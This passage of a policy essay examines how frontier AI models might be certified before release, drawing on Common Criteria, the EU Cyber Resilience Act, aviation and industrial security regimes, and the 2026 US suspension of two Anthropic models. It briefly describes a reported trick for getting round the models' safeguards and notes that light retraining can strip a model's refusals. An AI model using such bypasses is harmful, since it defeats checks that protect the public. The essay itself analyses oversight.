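| *Certified Safe* | The developer, with an agency repeating a sample | The agency | Yes |
| Anthropic | The developer, with an independent evaluator reviewing its work | An agency, possibly through a court | Not expressly |
| Hassabis | An industry-funded body, with federal agencies | The body | Not at first, later yes |
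| OpenAI | CAISI | The developer | Until CAISI finishes or the deadline passes |

All of these arrangements depend on access to the model. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers currently decide, one release at a time, which outsiders may test a model, and require them to sign confidentiality agreements. This gives assessors reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Nguyen and colleagues propose putting funding and access in the same multi-year agreement, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. They add that a body with early access to every leading model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies.

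Several rival executives supported Hassabis's plan, and the Trump administration drafted an executive order to create such a body. But the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### Competing assessors and the Californian law

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose something between a government agency and an industry body. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every covered developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve the results. Private regulators could pay the salaries AI experts command, which governments struggle to match.

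This could work well for harms that happen often enough to count. It is less suited to rare catastrophes, because a poor regulator may have a clean record for years. If a poor regulator has four clients, each with an independent 3% chance of a catastrophe every year, there is a 54% chance that nothing will have happened after five years. Until a catastrophe happened, the government could not tell the poor regulator from a good one by results alone. It would have to inspect the regulators' work, which takes much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

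California has considered voluntary certification. The law firm Pillsbury suggested that an early draft of the state's Senate Bill 813 might have given developers a defence against lawsuits if they held a certificate from an approved private body. This would have given developers a strong incentive to apply, but also made a lenient certificate very valuable. A January 2026 version would have set up a state commission on AI standards, according to *SB 813* by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

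Legislators removed both features before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to decide how it will recognise "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit to the agency's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

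This is at most a first step toward a scheme against proliferation, because a careless developer can ignore it. But a later law that required audits could draw on the list of recognised auditors. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California is implementing SB 53, also concludes that the state needs more capacity for outside assessment. Legislators may soon return to the question. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the proposed Assure Act would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

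### Choosing the lenient assessor

Developers who choose their own assessors have an incentive to pick the least demanding one. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators, for example on how rigorously they explain their conclusions, and randomly assign the best ones to developers when the stakes are high.

Suppose that four of five licensed evaluators would each wrongly approve a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the fifth would do so 60% of the time. A developer of such a model who can choose the evaluator could pick the fifth and have a 60% chance of approval. Random assignment would lower that chance to 20%, and excluding the fifth evaluator after a bad rating would lower it to 10%.

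Random assignment, however, needs a pool of competent evaluators, and Anthropic acknowledges that a mature one does not yet exist. Evaluators also specialise, so a random draw could assign a cybersecurity team to test a model's knowledge of biological viruses. That would remove the bias, but the assessment would lose most of its value.

### Payment by the firm assessed

An assessor who depends on a developer's fees may hesitate to fail its model. Nguyen and colleagues compare such assessors to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

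California's law lets assessors accept market rates from the companies they assess, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Illinois has a similar rule for auditors. These rules prevent the most direct form of bribery, but an assessor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to favor the company.

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund that pays the assessors, so no developer could punish a strict assessor by taking its business elsewhere. But the developers might still share an interest in lenient standards. FINRA, which regulates US brokerages, gets its money from the whole industry, and Kahn reports repeated complaints that it is too lenient. One of its former heads of enforcement said that some large brokerages find an occasional fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms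 "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities lawyers, thought at least 13 firms deserved the label.

Nguyen and colleagues would therefore use the industry's money to fund shared testing equipment, but not the writing of standards. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) goes further and would confine self-regulatory bodies to a narrow role under public oversight.

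Public money brings a different danger, political pressure. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. An agency that could block releases might favour the president's friends or fail a developer because it had fallen out with the government. Anthropic proposes to address this by requiring the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard and by giving developers a quick appeal to the courts.

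### Delegation to the maker and the Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators often let a manufacturer do part of the assessment, because its engineers know the product best. The FAA authorises some employees of aircraft companies to check compliance on its behalf, although the companies still pay them. It relied heavily on such employees at Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX.

The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing concealed important facts about the software from the FAA, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it. Boeing had also persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement about warnings to the crew. After the two crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

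The FAA had a detailed standard, long experience and the power to refuse certification. These were of little use because the agency lacked the facts about the software, and the people who understood it worked for Boeing. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with that work.

AI regulators would start out even more dependent on developers. Under both *Certified Safe* and Anthropic's framework, the developer runs most of the tests. The remedies are repeat runs of some of them by the agency, penalties for false statements and protection for employees who speak up. Anthropic would also like the government to build enough expertise to do the evaluators' job itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment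 by a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers to assess.

*Certified Safe* is fairly optimistic that AI developers would behave better than Boeing did. A company that needs approval for a new model every year has more to lose from the regulator's distrust than one that seldom designs a new aircraft. This is plausible in ordinary times, but less so if a developer believes its next model will put it permanently ahead of its rivals, because it may then care little about later approvals.

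Assessors may also go easy on a company they hope to work for. Anthropic suggests a cooling-off period before an evaluator may take a job with a developer. But most people who can test frontier models have worked for one of the few companies that build them, or could earn far more by joining one. In 2026 the Trump administration replaced Colin Burns, its first choice to lead CAISI, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months.

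## How security certification has worked for computer products and hazardous industries

Governments have run a shared scheme for certifying the security of computer products since about 2000, and American regulators enforce security standards in industries from nuclear power to health care. These schemes, though not designed to slow the spread of AI, have already had to deal with assessors paid by the product's maker, products that change after certification, and flaws that every assessor missed.

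### How Common Criteria works

Common Criteria is the main international method for evaluating the security of computer products, such as routers, operating systems and the chips in identity cards. Patel (2026) describes the method in *SoK*, drawing on experience as an evaluator at an American commercial laboratory.

A company that wants a certificate for a router begins by writing a security target, a document that lists the security functions it claims for the router and specifies which parts will be examined. It may take most of the list from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. It then hires an accredited laboratory. The evaluators set up the router by following the company's manual, test each claimed function and look for weaknesses. For example, they may check whether the router rejects forged credentials. A government body then reviews the laboratory's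 work and issues the certificate. The public can read the security target and a summary report, but not the laboratory's full technical report.

Certificates traditionally carry an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluators examined more evidence about how the company designed, built and tested the product, not that the product has more protections. The United States has dropped these levels and now expects every product of a given type to match the same protection profile exactly.

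An evaluation usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Companies pay for it largely because governments require certificates for some of their own purchases, so a firm with no such customers can ignore the scheme. In the United States, agencies can buy only certified products for national security systems.

The certificate covers one version of the product, in one configuration, and only the functions inside the boundary. Because the company draws the boundary, it can leave out the features that customers use most. It can also declare that another system will provide some of the security. If the security target assumes that the customer's own directory handles logins, for example, the evaluators do not test logins. Patel thinks each such assumption may be reasonable, but that enough of them leave the evaluation with little value. An AI developer could similarly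 get a model certified in a setup that only answers questions, then sell it as an agent with internet access. A scheme for AI would therefore work better if the authority drew the boundary.

Independent testing catches false claims. In a typical case that Patel describes, the security target lists twelve encryption options, but the evaluators can find only nine. In another, a router accepts credentials that it should reject. The company has often copied its claims from the documents for an earlier version, and is rarely trying to deceive.

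Evaluators can record that a product worked more easily than they can record why it refused something. When a router rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, their recording shows the connection closing but not the reason. Assessors of AI models face a similar problem when a model declines to explain how to make a toxin. The model may have classified the request as dangerous, or it may have misinterpreted the question and would answer a clearer one.

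Patel's account rests on public documents and one person's experience at one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. It explains how evaluations go wrong but does not establish how often they do.

### Whether certified products have fewer flaws

The best statistics come from *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), which used software to match the products covered by 5,356 Common Criteria certificates with known flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database. It found at least one flaw for 362 certificates, or about 7%.

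Some of the other 93% may also have had flaws, because the software missed some matches and many flaws never enter the database. Makers of smart cards, for example, seldom report flaws there, so Janovsky and colleagues left smart cards out of the rest of their statistics.

About 41% of the matched flaws were already public when the product received its certificate. In principle, an evaluator could have found these by searching the database. However, the matching software compared only the first two parts of a version number, so it may have counted some flaws that the maker had fixed before the evaluation.

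Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether products with higher assurance levels did better, using a correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no relationship, and a negative number means that higher levels go with fewer or milder flaws. The correlation was −0.02 for the number of flaws, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.28 for their average severity. The link with severity was a little stronger for two requirements, how thoroughly the evaluators looked for vulnerabilities (−0.34) and how carefully the maker tracked versions (−0.35).

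They call these relationships strong, which seems overstated. Squaring −0.28 gives about 0.08, so the assurance level accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in how the products rank by severity. Even this may not be an effect of certification, because companies that apply for a high level may be more careful to begin with.

The study also doesn't compare certified products with similar uncertified ones, which is the comparison that matters most. The nearest substitute is to compare the kinds of flaw found in certified products and in open-source projects. The most common flaw in certified products was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes data past the end of the memory reserved for it. The eight most common weaknesses in an earlier study of open-source projects were all among the 15 most common in certified products. Certification has evidently not eliminated ordinary programming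 mistakes, though it may have made them rarer.

Some evidence suggests that makers handle flaws poorly after certification. Under Common Criteria, a maker can issue a "maintenance update" for a minor change without repeating the whole evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 such updates for products with known flaws. In one, the maker apparently left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the manual to make sure it stayed switched off. In another, the maker fixed three flaws three years after certification, although all three had been public before the certificate was issued. Several makers argued that a flaw lay outside the certified boundary, and gave their reasons in a report the public cannot see.

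Security certificates rarely seem to be ended early because of known flaws. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 certificates that lasted less than a year, and only two of the products had a recorded flaw. A certification scheme meant to counter proliferation would need an authority more willing to withdraw certificates.

### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Security chips in identity cards and login keys store secret cryptographic keys and undergo some of the most demanding evaluations. For years, evaluators nevertheless missed two flaws in chips from the German maker Infineon.

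ROCA was a flaw in key-generation software that let an attacker work out some users' private keys from their public ones. Janovsky and colleagues traced it to two chip certificates whose numbers date from 2012, about five years before researchers disclosed the flaw in 2017. More than 100 other certificates refer to those two. A smart card maker can rely on the certificate of the chip inside the card instead of having the chip evaluated again, but any mistakes the first evaluator made then carry over to the card.

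The same linked certificates made it hard to trace which products were affected. On 20 June 2017, a memo to all EU members named two affected products and a company that had built the chip into its own platform, but not the chip's maker. Estonia's identity cards contained a different certified chip with the same faulty software, so following the references from the products in the memo would not have led to the cards. The Estonian government learned of the problem only at the start of September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could use the cards to vote online.

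An AI authority could have the same difficulty. If someone found a way around a model's safeguards, the authority would need a list of the products that contained the model or altered versions of it under other names.

The EUCLEAK flaw went unnoticed for even longer, through 14 years and about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab disclosed it in September 2024. The time Infineon's software took to do one calculation varied slightly with a secret number. An attacker who had the device and suitable laboratory equipment could recover the key by measuring the device's electromagnetic emissions.

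Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain why all 80 evaluations missed the flaw. If each had had an independent 5% chance of finding it, the chance of all of them missing it would have been 0.95⁸⁰, or less than 2%. Either each evaluation had almost no chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations were not independent, perhaps because the laboratories used similar methods and relied on earlier results. Similarly, ten assessors who test an AI system with the same questions may provide little more assurance than one.

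The evaluations may still have been useful despite both failures. EUCLEAK required physical access and considerable skill, and the evaluators may have forced Infineon to fix many flaws that were easier to exploit. Outsiders cannot count the flaws that makers fixed before certification, because the laboratories' full reports are confidential. An AI authority could make its scheme easier to judge by publishing how many flaws its assessors find, even if it kept the details secret.

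### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Common Criteria depends on customers asking for certificates. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) instead makes a security assessment a condition of sale. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must show that almost any product containing software meets the law's cybersecurity requirements before they put it on the EU market.

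Most manufacturers covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will assess their own products. An independent guide to the law, cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies Started to Apply* (2026), explains which products need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

| Type of product | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Games, photo editors | The manufacturer |
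| Important, class I | Browsers, password managers | The manufacturer if it fully applies an approved standard or certification scheme, otherwise an outside assessor |
| Important, class II | Firewalls | An outside assessor |
| Critical | Smart cards | Possibly a European certification scheme, once one is available |

This division keeps the workload manageable because only the products whose failure would do the most harm need outside assessors. The rules for designating these assessors took effect on 11 June 2026, but the EU's official database still listed none on 8 September. Member states are supposed to have designated enough assessors by 11 December 2026, although each designation takes months.

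Assessment bodies seem interested in the work. About 300 of their representatives attended an event in April, according to the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). But an assessor must be shown to be competent before a country can designate it, and the standards for judging products were not ready, so the Commission was suggesting other ways to accredit assessors in the meantime. Experts at the meeting also expected competition for appointments, partly because makers of ordinary products might want an outside assessment that the law does not require. Finland's cybersecurity centre, Kyberturvallisuuskeskus, warns in *Business opportunities for notified bodies under the CRA* that a shortage of assessors could keep products off the market.

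Late standards make the shortage worse. A browser company can assess its own product only if there is a standard to apply, and otherwise has to wait for an outside assessor. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard appeared on 18 November 2026, with more than 30 others still in preparation. It sets out general principles, and detailed standards for particular types of product are to follow. The timetable in the Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* schedules another batch for 30 October 2027, which would leave manufacturers six weeks to apply those standards before the law takes full effect.

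An AI scheme would have far fewer products to assess, but it would start with fewer assessors and less mature standards. The EU allowed three years between the law's entry into force and its full application, and may still have too little capacity to assess products. If an AI law banned uncertified models from a fixed date and the assessors were not ready, the government would have to stop every release, postpone the ban or let developers assess themselves. It would be tempted to postpone or to allow self-assessment, and either would leave the public with little of the promised protection.

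The Act is also narrower than a scheme against proliferation would have to be, because it covers whether attackers can break into a product but not whether customers can use the product to attack someone else.

### One European certificate in seven years

The EU has also struggled to create voluntary certificates. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 allows it to set up certification schemes that apply in every member country, but by early 2026 it had adopted only one. That scheme dates from 2024 and is based on an existing method, Common Criteria. Two more, for digital identity wallets and outsourced security services, were still in development, according to the European Commission.

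The Commission's proposed revision of the law suggests that progress was so slow because deadlines and responsibilities were too loose and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was short of resources. Under the proposal, ENISA would normally have one year to draft a scheme after the Commission asked for it, and would be responsible for keeping it up to date. The proposal would also increase ENISA's budget by more than 75%.

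Politics was another obstacle, as work on a scheme for cloud services stalled during a dispute over sovereignty. The question was whether providers should also have to be protected from the influence of foreign governments, which laboratory tests cannot settle. The Commission now wants to address it in separate legislation so that work on the cloud scheme can resume. For mobile networks, however, the revision would stop assessors from certifying equipment made by "high-risk" suppliers, no matter how well it performed in tests.

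An AI scheme would probably face the same dispute, since governments may distrust a model because of where its developer is based. Separating that judgement from the technical assessment would keep a certificate's meaning clear, even if a government still refused to admit the model.

The revised law would also let a company certify its general security, not just its products, and use the certificate as evidence that it complies with other EU laws. The Commission similarly plans to count Common Criteria certificates toward compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act. This would spare companies duplicate assessments, but a mistaken certificate would have greater consequences. At the June meeting, some experts asked what would happen to a product's legal status if its Common Criteria certificate were withdrawn.

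### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemical sites and other industries

A certificate for an AI developer's defences would resemble the security rules for a nuclear plant more than a certificate for a router. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, examines how the United States enforces security in nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care, payment cards and government contracting. The study refers to seven regimes but lists eight. It also draws on interviews with 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI laboratories at the time.

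Mitch and colleagues concluded that a security certification regime needs a capable organisation to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. When one of these was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more frequent. The finding is plausible, but it rests mostly on evidence about compliance. There was too little public data on actual security to tell which regimes protected their industries best.

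Nuclear power has the strictest enforcement. Nobody may operate a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can suspend or revoke it. The commission requires operators to report incidents and performance figures, and concentrates its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems.

Chemical sites had a more flexible system. It covered only sites that held more than certain quantities of dangerous chemicals, and it set 18 objectives, such as preventing theft and protecting computer systems. Each site chose measures to suit its circumstances and submitted a security plan to the government. A fence might suit a factory, for example, but a university that stores chemicals in one building would do better to control who enters that building.

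Reviewers found in 2020 that the government had not updated the chemical programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years. In 2023 the programme's legal authority expired, and the responsible agency could no longer enforce the rules. The same could happen to an AI regime that is given a limited term, perhaps because the technology changes so quickly, if legislators failed to renew it.

Other regimes had too few staff. The American rules for protecting medical records cover more than a million health care providers, insurers and related businesses. Between 2010 and 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30%, at one point to only 60, while incidents and complaints rose sharply. The programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies was so slow that some agencies used unauthorised services instead. Long waits for AI certification could similarly drive customers to uncertified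 models.

Assessors with poor tools can also issue certificates to insecure firms. The payment card industry uses automated scanners to check shops' and banks' networks. Independent researchers tested the scanners and found that some did not reliably detect known vulnerabilities, and that firms with serious weaknesses had received certificates.

An electricity industry body promoted voluntary standards for years, but it could not enforce them, and some companies did not fully comply. After the blackout of 2003, the largest in the grid's history, Congress gave the body power to penalise companies that violated the standards. Electricity companies had a strong shared interest in making the standards work, since a failure at one company can cut off another's customers. AI developers may have a weaker shared interest in security, because the public would bear most of the harm from a stolen model.

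Even regulators with strong powers rarely used them. Most gave firms a chance to correct faults under an agreed plan and reserved penalties for serious, repeated or deliberate violations. This approach makes sense for a hospital with an outdated password policy, but it is riskier for a developer with a dangerous model, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once and may do so before the developer has corrected the faults.

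### From self-assessment to CMMC

American defence contracting shows the risk of relying on self-assessment. The Department of Defense's contracts require contractors to protect the sensitive but unclassified information it shares with them, and at first it let them attest to their own compliance. Its inspector general audited a sample of contractors in 2019 and found that they had not consistently put the required controls in place. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and some did not manage known vulnerabilities properly.

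The department responded by tightening its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Many contractors must now pass an independent assessment to win and keep contracts. Those that handle less sensitive information may still assess themselves.

In health care, the government also relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years of the medical records rules. When it began to audit organisations without waiting for complaints, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. In both cases, firms had a legal duty to comply, yet inspectors found widespread failures. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but an AI developer that assesses its own defences may be just as mistaken about them.

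Outside assessment can also deter firms from government work. According to Mitch and colleagues, many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the defence rules a serious barrier, and some give up the work. Those firms no longer have to meet the standard, which the department can tolerate because it also stops sending them sensitive information. An AI developer that gave up government contracts, however, would still have its dangerous model.

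### RAND's three models for AI

Mitch and colleagues used these cases to design three possible regimes for AI. They also considered a fourth option, in which developers would regulate themselves while the government shared intelligence with them, helped vet their staff and tested their defences.

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
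| Who must comply | Every developer of a high-risk model | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Developers that join a consortium |
| Who checks | A new institute in the Commerce Department | Outside assessors, under an extended cloud programme | Outside auditors and an industry committee |
| Main sanction | Fines and suspension of operations | Loss of authorisation | Loss of the certificate and public disclosure |
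| Expected security | High | Medium | Medium to low |
| Burden on industry | High | Medium | Low |

Under government-enforced standards, developers would register their models, and the institute would assign each model to a risk tier based on how much computation was used to train it. Each developer would then submit a security plan for approval, and government teams would inspect its premises and try to break into its systems. This is the only one of the three regimes that developers would have to join, and the only one meant to withstand attacks by foreign states.

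Federal purchasing rules would not need a new act of Congress, and a consortium could draw on engineers who know which measures work in practice. But because both regimes are voluntary, they would have to avoid standards so strict that developers stayed away, which is a serious handicap for a scheme meant to prevent proliferation.

The security ratings in the table are judgements, and the four foundations give reason to doubt the most optimistic ones. The government regime would deserve its "high" rating only if Congress funded enough experts and renewed their powers, which it failed to do for the chemical programme. An underfunded institute with broad legal powers might achieve less than a competent purchasing programme.

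### Certifying a product that keeps changing

Software changes between inspections, whereas a nuclear plant or a chemical site may stay much the same. A Common Criteria certificate covers one version of a product, so a customer who installs a security update may have a safer product that nobody has certified. A customer who keeps the certified version may be running software with a publicly known flaw.

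AI has made this dilemma more acute. In 2026, frontier models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and the European Commission announced an action plan in May because attackers could use such models too. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what faster discovery does to a certificate. Suppose that people find serious flaws in a certified version at random, at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance that nobody has found one after *t* years is:

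e^(−*rt*)

At a rate of one flaw every two years, the version has a 61% chance of having no known serious flaw after one year and an 8% chance after five. If AI tools raise the rate to two flaws a year, the chance after one year falls to 14%. The certificate would then have to expire after three months for the chance at expiry to be 61%.

The simplest approach is to assess every new version in full. The customer then knows exactly what the assessor examined, but the delay can be longer than the product's useful life. If a laboratory had begun a twelve-month evaluation when Moonshot released Kimi K3, and the company had kept releasing a new version every four months, the certificate would have arrived with the third successor. Full reassessment also penalises developers for repairing faults, since every repair creates an uncertified version.

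An approved update process avoids much of the delay by letting the maker release minor changes itself, but the scheme must then define "minor". Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a product that has had a "substantial modification" counts as a new one, and whoever makes or commissions the change takes on the manufacturer's duties. The law firm Linklaters reports that the Commission's draft guidance focused on whether a software update opens new ways to attack the product or materially alters existing ones. Another firm, Addleshaw Goddard, notes that under the final guidance even a security update may count as substantial.

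This test is based on risk, so it suits AI better than the EU's computation threshold for modified models. It could apply even to a small amount of training that removed a model's refusals.

Such a test is difficult to apply to a model, however. An engineer who patches a router can often point to the lines of code that changed and argue that the rest of the product works as before. Further training can alter weights throughout a model, and nobody can reliably predict the effects by inspecting them. Training a model to write better software may also make it better at hacking. The developer would therefore have to repeat the safety tests after each round of training, including those for abilities it did not mean to change. Many of these tests are automated, so repeating them need not take long.

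Common Criteria's maintenance updates also show why the maker should not make the final decision on what is minor. The public could not read makers' analyses of why a flaw did not matter. An AI authority could keep such analyses confidential, but it should read them itself and repeat a sample of the tests. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring would need a similar check. Otherwise, the authority would be trusting the developer's own account of each new model.

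Expiry dates deal with changes that happen even if a developer leaves a model alone. Attackers invent new tricks, and users find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. A certificate for safeguards might therefore last a few months, while one for a data centre's locks and guards might last a few years. An expiry date also gives the developer a reason to cooperate with a new assessment, because its permission to sell lapses otherwise. But regular renewals put pressure on assessors, who may approve one hastily when millions of customers depend on the model.

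A workable scheme would probably combine these methods. A developer could release small updates after passing agreed tests, but adding a new ability, weakening a safeguard or publishing the weights would require a full assessment. The certificate would expire after a fixed period, or sooner if someone found a serious way around the safeguards. For a closed model, the authority could then order the developer to suspend access until it had fixed the fault. Nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model, so its first assessment would have to be the strictest.

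## The power to stop an uncleared release in the United States, the European Union and China

Even the strictest assessment achieves little if a developer can lawfully release a model without it. By late 2026, authorities in the United States, the European Union and China could each stop some releases. China required many public AI services to get clearance before launch. The EU could order changes or a withdrawal. The United States had no law written specifically to stop releases.

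### Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early. The government helps to choose these partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

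All of this is voluntary. According to the text published by the White House, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Earlier plans seem to have gone further. According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had publicly compared the scheme to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. Earlier drafts also gave the government 90 days of access instead of 30, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026).

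A developer could therefore skip the review without breaking the order. But the sentence about licensing limits only what one section of the order authorises. It does not change the government's powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to either model, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality at such short notice, so within hours it switched off both models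 for everyone.

Officials call this kind of order an "is-informed" letter, because it privately informs a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. An order covering every foreign person was unprecedented.

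The government did not publish its reasons. Mayer Brown cites press reports that another American company had warned officials about a way round the models' safeguards that gave access to their full hacking abilities. The method officials described to Anthropic was much less alarming, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was a narrow trick, essentially asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in having this account believed, but the government released nothing that would let an outsider check it.

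Both sides might have been right about the facts and still disagreed, because no published standard defined how serious a bypass had to be to justify a recall. Before the launch, testers from the American government, Britain's AISI and private organisations had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks most of what the safeguards block. Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. It argued that almost no frontier model could go on sale if a single narrow bypass justified a recall.

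That objection is sound, since no amount of testing can prove that safeguards never fail. A workable standard would have to depend on how much dangerous help a bypass provides, how easily others can repeat it, and whether they could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic says the trick would have passed on the last criterion because the same help was available elsewhere.

On 26 June, a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention any exemption for Fable 5. Four days later, Lutnick wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence, as Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

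For 18 days, the order largely prevented misuse of the two models through ordinary access. Open-weight models trailed frontier models in hacking ability by a much longer period, four to seven months. The partial exemption was probably the most useful step because it gave some defenders access to Mythos 5 while the general restriction still applied.

### Why export law is a poor substitute

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation meant to keep sensitive items from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

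The department appeared to treat a model itself as controlled technology, and it treated a customer's remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown considers both readings new. An earlier rule had covered only weights, and in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked this power. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order overturned.

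Even if the courts accept the department's reading, export law serves a different purpose from certification. It controls which foreigners may receive a technology, while an assessor examines whether the technology is safe to release. The order became a general recall only because Anthropic could not verify its customers' nationality. Otherwise, the company could have kept selling Fable 5 to Americans, including American criminals.

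Export law also does little to stop the release of open-weight models. American export rules generally do not apply to software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, so the government would have to issue an order before the developer posted the weights. Such an order would be hard to enforce against a Chinese company like Moonshot.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

OpenAI had planned to offer GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes Altman calling the change "bad news". OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad launch.

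The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to licensing, because the administration decided what standard a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, came to a similar conclusion. It had argued from the start that the supposedly voluntary programme was involuntary.

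Anthropic was literally subject to licensing, because for 18 days it needed government permission to supply the two models to foreigners. OpenAI received only a request, but it had just seen a competitor lose its newest products overnight, so refusing would have carried a commercial risk that the executive order does not mention.

A licensing law sets out when every developer must apply, what the authority will examine and how long the decision will take. Two cases in one month do not amount to such a system. If the administration has rules of this kind, they are in a framework that it has refused to publish.

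### The secret framework

The administration finished the framework around the beginning of August. Few of its features are known, but it reportedly would exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*).

The exemption may be meant to avoid a new dispute over banning open-weight models, though it leaves the danger in place. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on the future of access to AI, says that Anthropic eventually satisfied officials about Fable 5 by explaining its classifiers, separate programs that make sure the model refuses dangerous requests. Open-weight models cannot rely on such protections, so a review that demanded them might have to reject every sufficiently dangerous open-weight model.

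The White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were largely absent. This is a new form of the complaint that regulation protects incumbents, because a start-up cannot budget for a review, or design a product to pass it, if only its largest competitors have seen the rules.

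On 9 September more than 25 organisations asked the president to publish the framework. In their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure to be made public. The signatories included the conservative group Americans for Prosperity as well as the Center for American Progress.

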